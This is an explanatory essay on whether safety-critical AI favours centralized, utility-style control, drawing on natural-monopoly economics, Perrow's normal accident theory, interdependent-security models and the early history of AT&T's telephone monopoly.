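# Does safety-critical AI push infrastructure toward centralized, utility-like control?

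## What would it mean to run AI like a utility?

Public utility regulation is the body of law governing businesses that supply essential services, such as electricity, water, railroads and telephones. These businesses are often privately owned, but unlike ordinary companies, they must charge fair prices, serve everyone who asks and keep the service running. Lawyers, economists and politicians now argue over whether artificial intelligence should be regulated in the same way, and some of the industry's leaders themselves compare it to a utility. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as foreseeing a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water."

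Safety is one reason to expect AI to be run like a utility. When a technology ties many parties together so closely that one party's failure harms the rest, societies have often put it under a regulated monopoly, a public operator or a single rule-maker. They may do the same with AI as it moves into such networks. But a regulated monopoly is very different from a single rule-maker, so whether safety pushes AI toward centralized control depends a good deal on what "control" means.

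### Safety-critical systems and tight coupling

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cut off services they depend on. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* also includes systems whose failure can seriously damage property or the environment, and gives medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as examples. Knight added that many ordinary information systems were becoming safety-critical because their failure can cause financial loss or even death.

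How far a failure spreads depends on how tightly the parts of a system are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, the parts have little slack between them, so a failure in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who brought the term into the study of disasters, defining tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items."

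Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells Perrow's everyday example of a morning before a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside, the neighbor's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike rules out the last way to get there. Each mishap is trivial and each had a backup. If the interview could start at any time that day, they would delay the applicant by an hour or two, but a fixed appointment leaves no time to recover. The morning also has some interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, since few people planning a route to an interview think about the coffee pot.

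Engineers also worry about single points of failure, components whose failure stops the whole system. According to a Gresham College account of safety engineering, engineers eliminate them where they can, but some, such as a helicopter's rotor blades, have no substitute.

### Four kinds of central control

"Central control" can mean at least four things, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

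- Central ownership: one firm or state body owns the system. A city can own its water pipes and hire a private company to run them.
- Central operation: one body runs the system in real time, whoever owns its parts. In much of the United States a system operator balances electricity supply and demand from moment to moment, using lines and power plants that belong to other companies.
- Central rule-making: one body sets binding safety rules for many owners and operators. The European Union has a similar arrangement for competition. Its Digital Markets Act places 22 obligations on seven large technology companies, by the count of de Streel (2026) in *EU Big Tech Laws*, and the Union neither owns nor runs any of the seven.
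- Central gatekeeping: one body decides who may enter, connect or release a product. Apple and Google choose which apps to allow in their app stores, a power that McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, notes is now the subject of antitrust lawsuits. Other companies write and own most of those apps.

An argument for one of these does not by itself support the others. For example, if a thousand hospitals used the same faulty diagnostic model, a single regulator could order them all to switch it off without owning the hospitals or the model.

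### Natural monopoly

The usual case for a single owner rests on cost, not safety. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, states the condition exactly. Let C(q) be the cost of producing a quantity q, and let several identical firms split the total quantity Q between them. The market is a natural monopoly if

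C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

however the firms divide the total, and if this holds over the whole range of market demand. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive.

In the simplest case, a firm pays a fixed cost F before it produces anything and then a constant cost c per unit, so C(q) = F + cq. If F is 100, c is 1 and demand is 50 units, one firm can supply the market for 100 + 50 = 150, or 3 per unit. Two firms making 25 units each spend 125 apiece, for a total of 250, or 5 per unit. The extra 100 is the second firm's fixed cost, like a second set of water pipes under the same street.

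Competition does not last long in such a market. If the two firms undercut each other until the price falls to 1, they spend a combined 250 and take in only 50. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the same point in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* with the example of a factory that can supply all the world's ping pong balls. A second factory would push prices so low that neither owner would recover their investment. A lone firm survives, but nothing stops it from charging far more than 3. Price regulation is the traditional remedy, but the firm loses money if the regulator sets the price below 3. At a price of 1, it would take in 50 against costs of 150.

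Natural monopoly also depends on the size of the market. Joskow gives a second cost function, C(q) = 1 + q², in which each further unit costs more than the last. One firm is cheaper than two only up to a total output of √2, or about 1.4 units. At 2 units, one firm spends 5, while two firms spend a total of 4. Rising demand can therefore end a natural monopoly even without a new invention. That never happens under the first formula, because it is always cheaper to spread one fixed cost over all the output.

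A serious weakness of the cost condition is that it assumes all the firms sell the same thing. McNish observes that almost all software would meet the condition, yet most programs face workable competition because they differ from one another. McNish would therefore require more than economies of scale or network effects before regulating: the product should vary little between suppliers, the monopoly part should be separable from the rest of the business and have held its position for some time, and intervention should serve a social purpose. McNish would also apply these criteria to a single asset or service instead of a whole company. Researchers disagree about whether AI meets even the cost condition. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, see monopoly or oligopoly in several parts of the industry, while Goldstein and Salib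 deny that general-purpose models are a natural monopoly.

### What makes a business a public utility

The law has never closely followed the economists' test. Joskow lists trucking, airlines and petroleum production among the industries that governments put under price and entry controls although they were clearly not natural monopolies. Sitaraman's list of businesses once under utility principles includes grain elevators, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawyers decided such cases by analogy, looking for what Sitaraman calls a family resemblance.

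Utilities tend to share two features. A utility usually provides an essential input, something many other activities need before they can start, as a mill town needed its railroad. Something also limits competition, whether natural monopoly, the difficulty or expense of switching suppliers, the need for neighboring providers to connect with each other, or network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. For example, a telephone that reaches the whole town is worth more than one that reaches half of it.

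Scholars disagree about what counts as a utility. De Streel contrasts a broad view, which goes back to the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis and covers private power over necessities in general, with a narrow view common among economists, which covers only natural monopolies and oligopolies. Critics from the Chicago school of economics went further and argued that regulation often does consumers more harm than good, because regulators know less than the firms they oversee and may come to serve those firms (regulatory capture). Only the narrow view requires showing that one supplier would be cheaper than two before calling AI a utility, and some of the dispute over AI is about which definition to use.

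Once a business counts as a utility, regulators have seven main tools.

| Tool | What it does | How it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Price control | A regulator sets or approves prices | Firms may earn a reasonable return on the capital they invest |
| Non-discrimination | Similar customers get similar terms | Firms had to publish their prices and charge everyone the posted rate |
| Universal service | Everyone can get a basic service at an affordable price | City customers often paid more than cost so that rural customers could pay less |
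| Interconnection | Rival networks must link up | US telephone companies had to connect with one another and let customers keep their numbers when they switched |
| Separation of business lines | A network owner must stay out of businesses that depend on the network | The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred US railroads from carrying most goods of companies in which they held a stake |
| Entry licences | A firm needs permission to operate | Regulators kept rivals out to prevent ruinous competition |
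| Public provision | Government supplies the service itself | A plain public service competes with private ones |

None of the seven requires a single operator. Most are forms of rule-making. The exceptions are the entry licence, which is gatekeeping, and public provision, which adds a public owner but may leave private firms operating alongside it.

The tools of utility regulation also have different aims. Price control combined with closed entry accepts a monopoly and tries to constrain its conduct, while interconnection and separation weaken the monopoly. De Streel describes a shift in American law since the late 1970s, from rules that assumed monopoly to rules that open an industry's bottlenecks to new entrants. European law started from the second approach. So a call to regulate AI like a utility could mean protecting one supplier or helping its rivals. Current proposals can mix the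 two. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed federal charters for AI companies, together with a split between those that own AI infrastructure and those that own AI systems.

Safety is a fairly small part of utility-style regulation. De Streel does include rules on continuity and resilience, which require providers to keep an essential service running through a crisis. But neither a price cap nor a duty to sell to everyone on equal terms makes a faulty product less dangerous.

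### The layers of AI

"AI" is also too broad a target for any of these tools. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers and show how a ChatGPT request passed through them in 2024. The user typed into an application, ChatGPT, which sent the request to a model, GPT-4. The model ran on a cloud computing platform, Microsoft's Azure, which rents out servers and network connections. The platform used chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured.

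Competition varies a great deal between these layers. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes chip production as highly concentrated among a few firms, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud market, and Equitable Growth adds that changing providers can be difficult and costly for customers. The model layer is more mixed. Some developers offer access only through an interface they control, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. At the application layer, new products appear all the time.

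Different tools suit different layers. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider barring cloud companies from businesses in the layers above them, making it easier to switch clouds, and requiring chip firms to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Goldstein and Salib prefer to study models as a separate market. This gives a clearer answer about models but, as they acknowledge, leaves out the effects of one company working at several layers. They point out that this can increase or reduce competition, and that Google began competing with Nvidia when it started making its own chips.

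The cloud and model layers also fail in different ways, which matters for safety. An outage at one cloud provider can stop many unrelated models at once, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy of it, whichever cloud it runs on.

### Three explanations for central control

Safety is one possible reason governments centralize control over some technologies and not others. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarizes Perrow's theory that complexity and tight coupling together make a major accident more likely over time, whatever precautions people add. A government might therefore want one body that can see the whole system and act quickly. If safety drives central control, that control should tend to follow accidents or near misses. It should also involve common rules or a common operator more often than a common owner, and persist when costs change.

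If the explanation is cost structure instead, governments would be expected to accept a single owner where a second network is wasteful, regulate its prices, and loosen their control once new technology or larger demand makes room for a rival. Joskow reports something close to this from the 1970s onward. Governments deregulated some industries completely, and in others they opened the competitive segments while still regulating the network.

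The remaining explanation is that utility regulation serves the interests of firms and politicians. Established companies gain from rules that keep out rivals, and politicians gain from cheap service for their voters or from influence over a powerful industry. This would help explain why trucking and airlines were regulated, which natural monopoly cannot. A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment suggests that the boundaries of utility law come partly from past and present politics, and notes that insurance was among the first industries the law covered. If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to sometimes ask for regulation, and the resulting rules to protect them whether or not they make anyone safer. But a benefit to business does not prove that companies have captured the regulator. Sitaraman points out that utility law is also meant to help businesses, for instance by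 giving those that depend on a network reliable service at fair prices.

These explanations are hard to separate in any single case, because a company that wants protection from rivals has good reason to talk about safety and wasteful duplication. Comparing the telephone, the power grid, air traffic control and computing helps, because danger, cost and political interest did not combine in the same way in all four.

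## Why would tightly coupled systems need central control?

Safety can push a technology toward central control only if a dangerous system is safer with one body in charge. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Sociologists and engineers who study accidents ask who should make decisions inside a hazardous system, such as a nuclear plant. Economists ask what happens when separate firms can harm one another and each decides alone how much to spend on protection.

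### Perrow's dilemma

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail at times, so engineers add alarms, backups and buffers. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact and defeat these safeguards, and tight coupling lets the failure spread. Perrow calls this a system accident. It is "normal" because it follows from the system's design, even if it is very rare.

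At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone hadn't arrived about two hours in and seen what the others had missed.

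Perrow concluded that tightly coupled systems need central control because their processes are fast and run in a fixed order, and only the top levels of the organization can see the state of the whole system. But he also concluded that complex interactions call for local decisions, because only the operators nearby can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs operators who follow orders immediately but also improvise, and Perrow doubted that any organization could manage both.

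| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams: centralize | Nuclear plants: centralize and decentralize at once |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines: either will do | Universities: decentralize |

Perrow found that risky systems fairly consistently erred toward centralization, and attributed this to designers and managers who prefer to concentrate power. So central control in a hazardous industry does not show that safety required it. Perrow accepted that immediate, centralized responses to failures had advantages, but saw no clear way out of the dilemma except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

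Companies often choose tight coupling because it is cheaper or faster. Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, which engineers scaled up from a smaller naval design, but the Canadian reactors are far less efficient. Perrow thought that almost all the systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled had since become simpler or looser. He recommended abandoning, sharply scaling back or redesigning those with the greatest potential for catastrophe, and did not include a stronger central authority among his recommendations.

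Even where a system stays tightly coupled, the need for a fast response alone is a poor reason to centralize. On a power grid, automatic equipment at individual plants reacts before a control room can, and airliners carry their own collision-avoidance devices. A better reason is that some decisions depend on conditions in several places at once, but this supports only central operation.

### Can an organization be both central and local?

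Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which did dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac et al., 2009) lists the features they credited, including technical expertise, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems. Front-line workers also had to be free to get around a "foolish" rule in a crisis. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes the answer to Perrow's dilemma: an organization can centralize its goals and safety culture while leaving decisions to front-line workers.

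Scott Sagan's work supported Perrow's theory. He compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defense system and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Groups within the system had their own interests to protect, and they often failed to learn from accidents. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses could also be evidence that the weapons were well defended, since none has ever detonated by accident.

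Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects both theories as they stand. She argues that the high-reliability research studied systems that were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the high-reliability researchers described organizations with nearly full technical knowledge of their operations, which rules out interactive complexity. If so, the successes of these organizations do not resolve the dilemma, because they show only that loosely coupled, well-understood systems can be safe, which Perrow never denied.

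Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of Perrow's definitions. Perrow explained coupling and complexity mainly through examples and lists of features, whereas engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as coupling in time, control and data, and protect against each differently. He also gave each industry a single rating, although two nuclear plants can have very different designs. He conceded in a footnote that some of the ratings may have come from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents, adding that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity."

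Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's theory predicts the wrong accidents. Commercial aircraft are very safe despite his high rating, while mining and some manufacturing are dangerous despite low ones. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Perrow was predicting system accidents and blamed most accidents in mining and manufacturing on ordinary, preventable failures of single components. Leveson and colleagues also count chemical plants as manufacturing, whereas Perrow classed these plants as complex and tightly coupled. The circularity of the ratings is harder to answer. If an industry gets a high rating because it has had accidents, the rating cannot explain the accidents, and a government cannot use it to decide which industries need a central operator.

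Leveson instead proposes starting from the hazard and trying to design it out. Perrow worried that every added safety device makes a system more complex. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about backups but consider them among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary complexity or loosen the coupling. They don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks. Engineers make many of these choices at the design stage, so a common design standard could require them without anyone running the system centrally.

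Staff can also stop following central procedures over time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues use this drift to try to reconcile the two theories. After years without an accident, staff gradually replace written procedures with whatever works locally, and the parts of the organization become more loosely coupled than its designers intended. When an emergency then requires close coordination, the staff are no longer ready for it.

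### Normal accidents in AI

AI researchers have mostly sided with Perrow in this debate. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI applications may be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Many models are so opaque that operators may not recognize a near miss, and so cannot learn from it. The systems also act fast, especially in competitive settings such as high-frequency trading, where a human supervisor may not be able to stop an error in time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the same effect in the military, where automation can tighten coupling and leave people less time to intervene.

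Operators face Perrow's dilemma here too, because they want to automate functions for speed but need to separate and decentralize them to respond flexibly to errors. Maas sees less danger where people act slowly on an AI's output, as courts do with software that informs sentencing, because someone has time to catch a mistake. In healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, all the parties share an interest in safe operation, which should make them more willing to exchange lessons.

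Maas's recommendations, which the paper describes as largely speculative, would mostly make the system less tightly coupled. Regulators could limit an AI's speed or autonomy outside the setting it was designed for. They could also encourage developers to share incident reports and use a variety of AI architectures. Variety makes a failure in one architecture less likely to bring down the rest, but it is hard to get from a single supplier.

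Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, disagreed with Maas about coupling. They classed the AI of the time as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few applications passed one model's output to another. That description is already out of date, because developers now run models as agents that call other models and outside software. Bianchi and colleagues expected coupling to tighten and suggested ways to loosen it. For example, if a language model could operate a car's brakes and steering, the car might ask the driver to confirm an action first.

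They also added two properties to Perrow's scheme. The first is incompleteness: AI systems work only up to a certain level of performance and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The second is availability, since far more organizations can run a model than can build a nuclear reactor. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses, an AI and the people around it must together function as a high-reliability organization. Bianchi and colleagues think this becomes less likely as the number of users grows.

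Williams and Yampolskiy partly answer Leveson's objection by rating a particular AI component and the thing it controls, instead of a whole industry. An assessor estimates how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how well operators can observe the system, how often they check it and how easily they could correct a fault. The assessor then scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, and repeats this for everything the AI controls. The results still depend a good deal on judgment. If an AI controls a reactor's cooling, the assessor might judge the worst case to be a lost day of work or harm to millions of people, depending on which backup systems the assessor expects to work.

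Perrow thought tight coupling creates a need for central decisions, but Williams and Yampolskiy say that centralization itself tightens coupling, although it reduces complexity. If they are right, putting AI under a central operator could increase the coupling that seemed to justify central control.

### When one firm's safety depends on another's

All of this concerns how to run a system once someone has authority over it. When thousands of organizations use a technology separately, there may be no such authority, and each one's safety depends partly on how careful the others are. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem using airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, neither of which inspected it. An airline that carefully screened its own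 passengers' bags could still have carried that one.

In a simple example with two identical firms, a failure costs a firm 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of causing its own failure and a 0.1 chance of causing one at its neighbor. Protection removes both risks, but it does not shield the firm from failures caused by its neighbor. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

| | Neighbor protects | Neighbor does not |
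|---|---|---|
| Protect, at a price of 220 | 220 | 320 |
| Protect, at a price of 190 | 190 | 290 |
| Do not protect | 200 | 280 |

The 280 is the sum of 200 (0.2 × 1,000) for the firm's own failure and 80 (0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000) for its neighbor's. The second calculation includes the 0.8 because Kunreuther and Heal assume a second failure adds nothing to the damage of the first.

If protection costs 220, a firm saves money by going without it, whatever its neighbor does. So neither firm buys protection and each expects to lose 280, although each would pay only 220 if both bought it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off.

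When the price of protection is 190, a firm should copy its neighbor. If the neighbor protects, the firm's total cost is 190 with protection and 200 without it. If the neighbor does not, the total is 290 with protection and 280 without it. The outcome is stable if both firms protect or if neither does, so they can get stuck without protection even though both would prefer to have it. The same is true at any price between 180 and 200. Below 180, each firm protects itself whatever its neighbor does, and above 280, protection is not worth buying even if both firms buy it.

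With more firms, the problem can become much worse, depending on the kind of harm. A bomb explodes only once, so with ten airlines the price below which each would protect itself regardless barely changes, from 180 to 180.9. But a virus can spread from one computer to all the others. If each unprotected computer has a 0.1 chance of infecting any other, an owner on a network of n computers, with nobody else protected, will buy protection only if it costs less than

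0.2 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 1,000

This comes to 180 for two computers, about 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. On a large network, protection is almost worthless to anyone who buys it alone, even if it would be well worth buying together. AI systems that act on one another's output would probably be more like the computers than the airlines.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer and treats safety as a matter of degree. Varian's example is a city wall, whose strength may depend on the total work everyone puts in. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point, so the least diligent builder determines how safe everyone is. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

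Weakest-link systems make a weaker case for compulsion than they seem to, because people are less tempted to free ride when slacking off lowers their own protection too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case. Varian finds that if all the parties are identical, the best outcome they can sustain voluntarily is also the best for the group, however many of them there are.

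The difficulty arises when safety costs some parties more than others. Suppose a system's reliability is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the lowest effort any firm makes, and three firms each value a working system at 1. A unit of effort costs two of the firms 0.1 and the third 0.4. The third firm stops at a reliability of 60%, and the others gain nothing by going further. The best level for the three together is 80%, because it depends on their average cost of 0.2 rather than the highest cost. As more firms join, one with even higher costs is likely to be among them, so reliability tends to fall. Easy access to AI is therefore a problem even if most users are careful.

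### Ways to coordinate

In many of these cases someone has to coordinate the firms but does not have to own them. When protection costs 190, a credible promise by one firm to protect itself may be enough, because the other then saves money by doing the same. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, extend this to larger groups and look for the smallest coalition whose commitment would lead everyone else to protect themselves. In the network of ten computers, with protection costing 150, seven owners would have to commit before the other three found it worthwhile to join.

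When protection costs 220, promises do not work, because a firm saves 20 by dropping its protection while its neighbor keeps paying. A regulator could require both firms to protect themselves and check that they do. It could also fine any firm that does not. A fine of just over 40 would make protection cheaper whatever the neighbor does, and so would a subsidy of the same size, at the government's expense. In either case, the regulator has to know roughly what protection costs and how well it works. If protection cost 300, requiring it would leave both firms worse off, because each would lose 280 without it. A rule also works best against a known danger, such as an unscreened bag, and helps much less against the surprises that worried Perrow.

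A private body can set the standard instead. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, could require its members to screen all bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that do not. The association would set the rule, but the airlines would still be separately owned and operated.

Liability leaves each firm to decide whether to protect itself but changes what it pays. If a firm had to compensate its neighbor for the harm it caused, going without protection would cost it 200 + 100 = 300 when the neighbor is protected, so it would choose to pay 220 for protection. But proving who caused the harm can be difficult. After Lockerbie, investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it came from. Varian also finds that strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it took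 care, fails in general in the weakest-link case. The system needs every firm to be careful, but a firm that expects full compensation has no reason to be. A negligence rule works better, with a court setting a level of care and only firms that fall below it having to pay.

Insurers could also get both firms to protect themselves, but probably not if each firm has its own insurer. If protection costs 190, an insurer that covers one firm and suspects that the neighbor is unprotected will cut the premium by only 180 when the firm protects itself, which is not enough to pay for the protection. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to protect themselves and cut each premium by 200. Kunreuther and Heal note that this insurer would have to be a monopolist or a public program, so the solution moves the concentration from the industry to its insurance. In *Interdependent Security: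 Implications for Homeland Security Policy and Other Areas*, Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002) favor combining regulation with insurance in many private settings.

A merger would work too. One owner of both firms would pay 440 for protection to avoid an expected loss of 560. But a fine or an enforceable standard achieves the same result and leaves two firms in business. The merged company would also still count only its own losses, so it would need a rule similar to a building code. One reason Kunreuther and Heal give for such codes is that a collapsing building can disrupt businesses and lives well beyond its owner's property.

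## Why did the telephone become a regulated monopoly?

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T and the local companies it controlled, together called the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. In the 1950s and 1960s, AT&T defended this control partly by arguing that one customer's faulty device could disturb other people's calls, so a single company had to be responsible for the whole system. But AT&T had won its monopoly decades earlier with different arguments.

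### Competition without connection

Bell's first monopoly came from its patents, which expired in 1893 and 1894. About 6,000 independent companies then entered the business, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Most of them were in towns that Bell had never wired. Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* reports that the number of telephones grew by an average of 6.3% a year in the last decade of the patents, and by 18% to 48% a year in the six years between 1895 and 1905 for which it gives figures. By 1907, the independents had 3.0 million telephones and Bell had 3.1 million.

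Prices fell too, with Bell's average revenue per telephone dropping from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president that year, pointed out that Bell's rates had fallen about as much in places where it had no rival, and credited the company's cost savings. Gabel replies that Bell had achieved nothing comparable while its patents lasted. The threat of a rival may also have held down prices in towns that did not yet have one.

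The competing systems usually did not connect, so a customer of one company could not call a customer of the other. This arrangement was known as dual service. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) finds that from 1900 to 1915 at least 45% of American cities with more than 5,000 people had two unconnected systems. About 13% of users, mostly businesses, subscribed to both and kept two telephones.

Under dual service, two unconnected telephone companies served the same town, so customers who subscribed to only one could not call those who subscribed only to the other. A town with 1,000 subscribers has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 possible pairs of callers. If each company serves 500 subscribers and nobody subscribes to both, only 249,500 of those pairs, about half, can talk.

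Mueller finds that until 1910 the independent telephone companies were no more eager than Bell to connect their networks, though historians have often blamed Bell for refusing. Each side gained an advantage by reaching people the other did not, so both raced to wire new places, especially in the countryside. Mueller argues that this race did more to spread the telephone than the regulated monopoly that followed.

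### Vail's case for one system

Vail wanted to end dual service by absorbing Bell's rivals, and he was willing to accept regulation in return. From 1907, AT&T's annual reports carried his slogan, "one system, one policy, universal service." He argued that competing companies duplicated each other's wires and switchboards and that the public eventually paid for the waste. *For Public Control*, a newspaper account of one of his reports to shareholders, quotes him as saying that public regulation had "come to stay." He called regulation inconsistent with effective competition and thought that good regulation would also remove the case for state ownership.

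AT&T's purchases of its rivals soon brought the threat of a federal antitrust suit. In December 1913, its vice president Nathan Kingsbury settled the matter in a letter to the attorney general. In the letter, now called the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its stake in Western Union, the country's dominant telegraph company. It also agreed not to buy competing telephone companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission objected, and to let independent exchanges use its long-distance lines.

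AT&T gave up little by making these promises, according to Broadband Breakfast. The right to connect covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and callers paid ten cents per call on top of the toll. Independents' customers could call Bell customers but could not receive calls from them. In 1917, the Justice Department began letting Bell buy an independent system if Bell sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. Bell and the independents used this rule to trade territory, which left more and more towns with a single telephone company.

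Congress lifted the remaining restriction on purchases with the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which allowed telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. By 1934, the commission had approved 271 of 274 requests. Bell's share of the country's telephones rose to 64% in 1921 and 83% in 1939, when the company also held 98% of the long-distance wire. The United States had tried public operation earlier, when the Post Office ran the telephone system for one year from August 1918.

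The monopoly was therefore largely in place before the Communications Act of 1934, which moved federal authority over telephones and broadcasting to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Less than 2% of telephone traffic crossed state lines at the time, so state commissions did most of the regulating. Mueller points out that the words "universal service" do not appear in the Act, and that its House sponsor said it did not change existing law. Later writers nonetheless often credited it with a policy of affordable service for everyone.

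### Waste, lobbying or fragmentation?

Mueller disputes the traditional explanation that the telephone was a natural monopoly, arguing that its costs never fitted the theory well. The switches of the time had to allow for every possible pair of callers, and growing from 100 to 1,000 subscribers raised the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from 4,950 to 499,500. The average cost per customer generally rose as an exchange grew, so regulators usually allowed higher rates. When the government sued AT&T decades later, economists' studies still conflicted on whether the company had economies of scale.

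However, a service can be a natural monopoly even when its average costs rise, as Joskow's second cost function shows. Two unconnected companies that each try to reach the whole town must also build much of the network twice. The economist Alfred Kahn cited this duplication to argue that the telephone was a natural monopoly, because customers who wanted to reach everyone would need two telephones, two lines and two bills.

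Mueller replies that Kahn had found a saving for customers, who need only one subscription, but had not shown that one company can produce the service more cheaply than several. Customers get this saving however many subscribers the system has. They would also get it if the law made rival companies connect their networks, so the service does not need a single owner. However, companies that have to connect have less reason to race each other into new territory.

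Mueller himself argues that Americans accepted a monopoly to end the fragmentation of dual service. "Universal service" first meant a single network on which any subscriber could call any other. The modern meaning, a telephone in every home with subsidies to keep it affordable, became standard only in the 1970s. Mueller's best evidence is that economists writing in the 1920s and 1930s, soon after the change to monopoly, gave unified service as the main reason for the change.

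Other historians put more weight on what AT&T stood to gain. *The Competitive Years*, a history of telephone policy from 1894 to 1914, says the Morgan banking group, which took control of AT&T in 1907, had seen federal regulation stabilize the railroads' prices without interfering in their management. Vail wrote in 1906 that a company might get "much less onerous" terms by agreeing to regulation early than by resisting it.

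AT&T also had reason to prefer state regulators to city governments. New York and Chicago supplied about a third of Bell's earnings, and either city could have held down the company's rates. The company set up an office to advise state legislators, and 31 states created commissions between 1910 and 1920. The commissions generally favored one connected network under one firm and moved local rates toward Bell's higher prices. The independents' trade association also supported regulation, because it gave members protected territories.

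Gabel likewise concludes that Bell used regulation to escape competition. The two accounts are only partly independent, since *The Competitive Years* takes much of its account from Gabel. But lobbying does not explain why so many customers also wanted regulation. Businesses, which often paid for two subscriptions, were among its leading advocates. Dual service probably gave the public a reason to want one network, and AT&T's lobbying helped ensure that a single network would have one dominant owner. Neither argument depended on safety, and none of these historians traces the monopoly to an accident.

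### Could outside equipment harm the network?

AT&T did use a safety argument to defend its monopoly once it had one. Its tariffs, the published terms of its service, barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied, and the company could cut off anyone who did. The rule made AT&T a private gatekeeper and also protected its manufacturing business, Western Electric, from competition.

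The first major challenge came from the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so people nearby could not overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in 1948 about AT&T's ban, and the FCC took seven years to dismiss the complaint because it found the device "deleterious to the telephone system."

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the FCC's decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956). The FCC had found no physical damage to the network, only that the speaker's voice could sound up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted to the person at the other end. The judges noted that speakers could produce much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, a practice AT&T accepted. They held that customers had a right to use their telephones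 in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

AT&T revised its tariff but continued to ban devices that linked the telephone network to other systems. One was the Carterfone, which let someone with a two-way radio, such as an oil worker far from a telephone line, talk to a telephone caller. An operator placed an ordinary handset in the device's cradle, so the Carterfone had no wired connection to the network. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, although telephone companies threatened to disconnect customers who used them.

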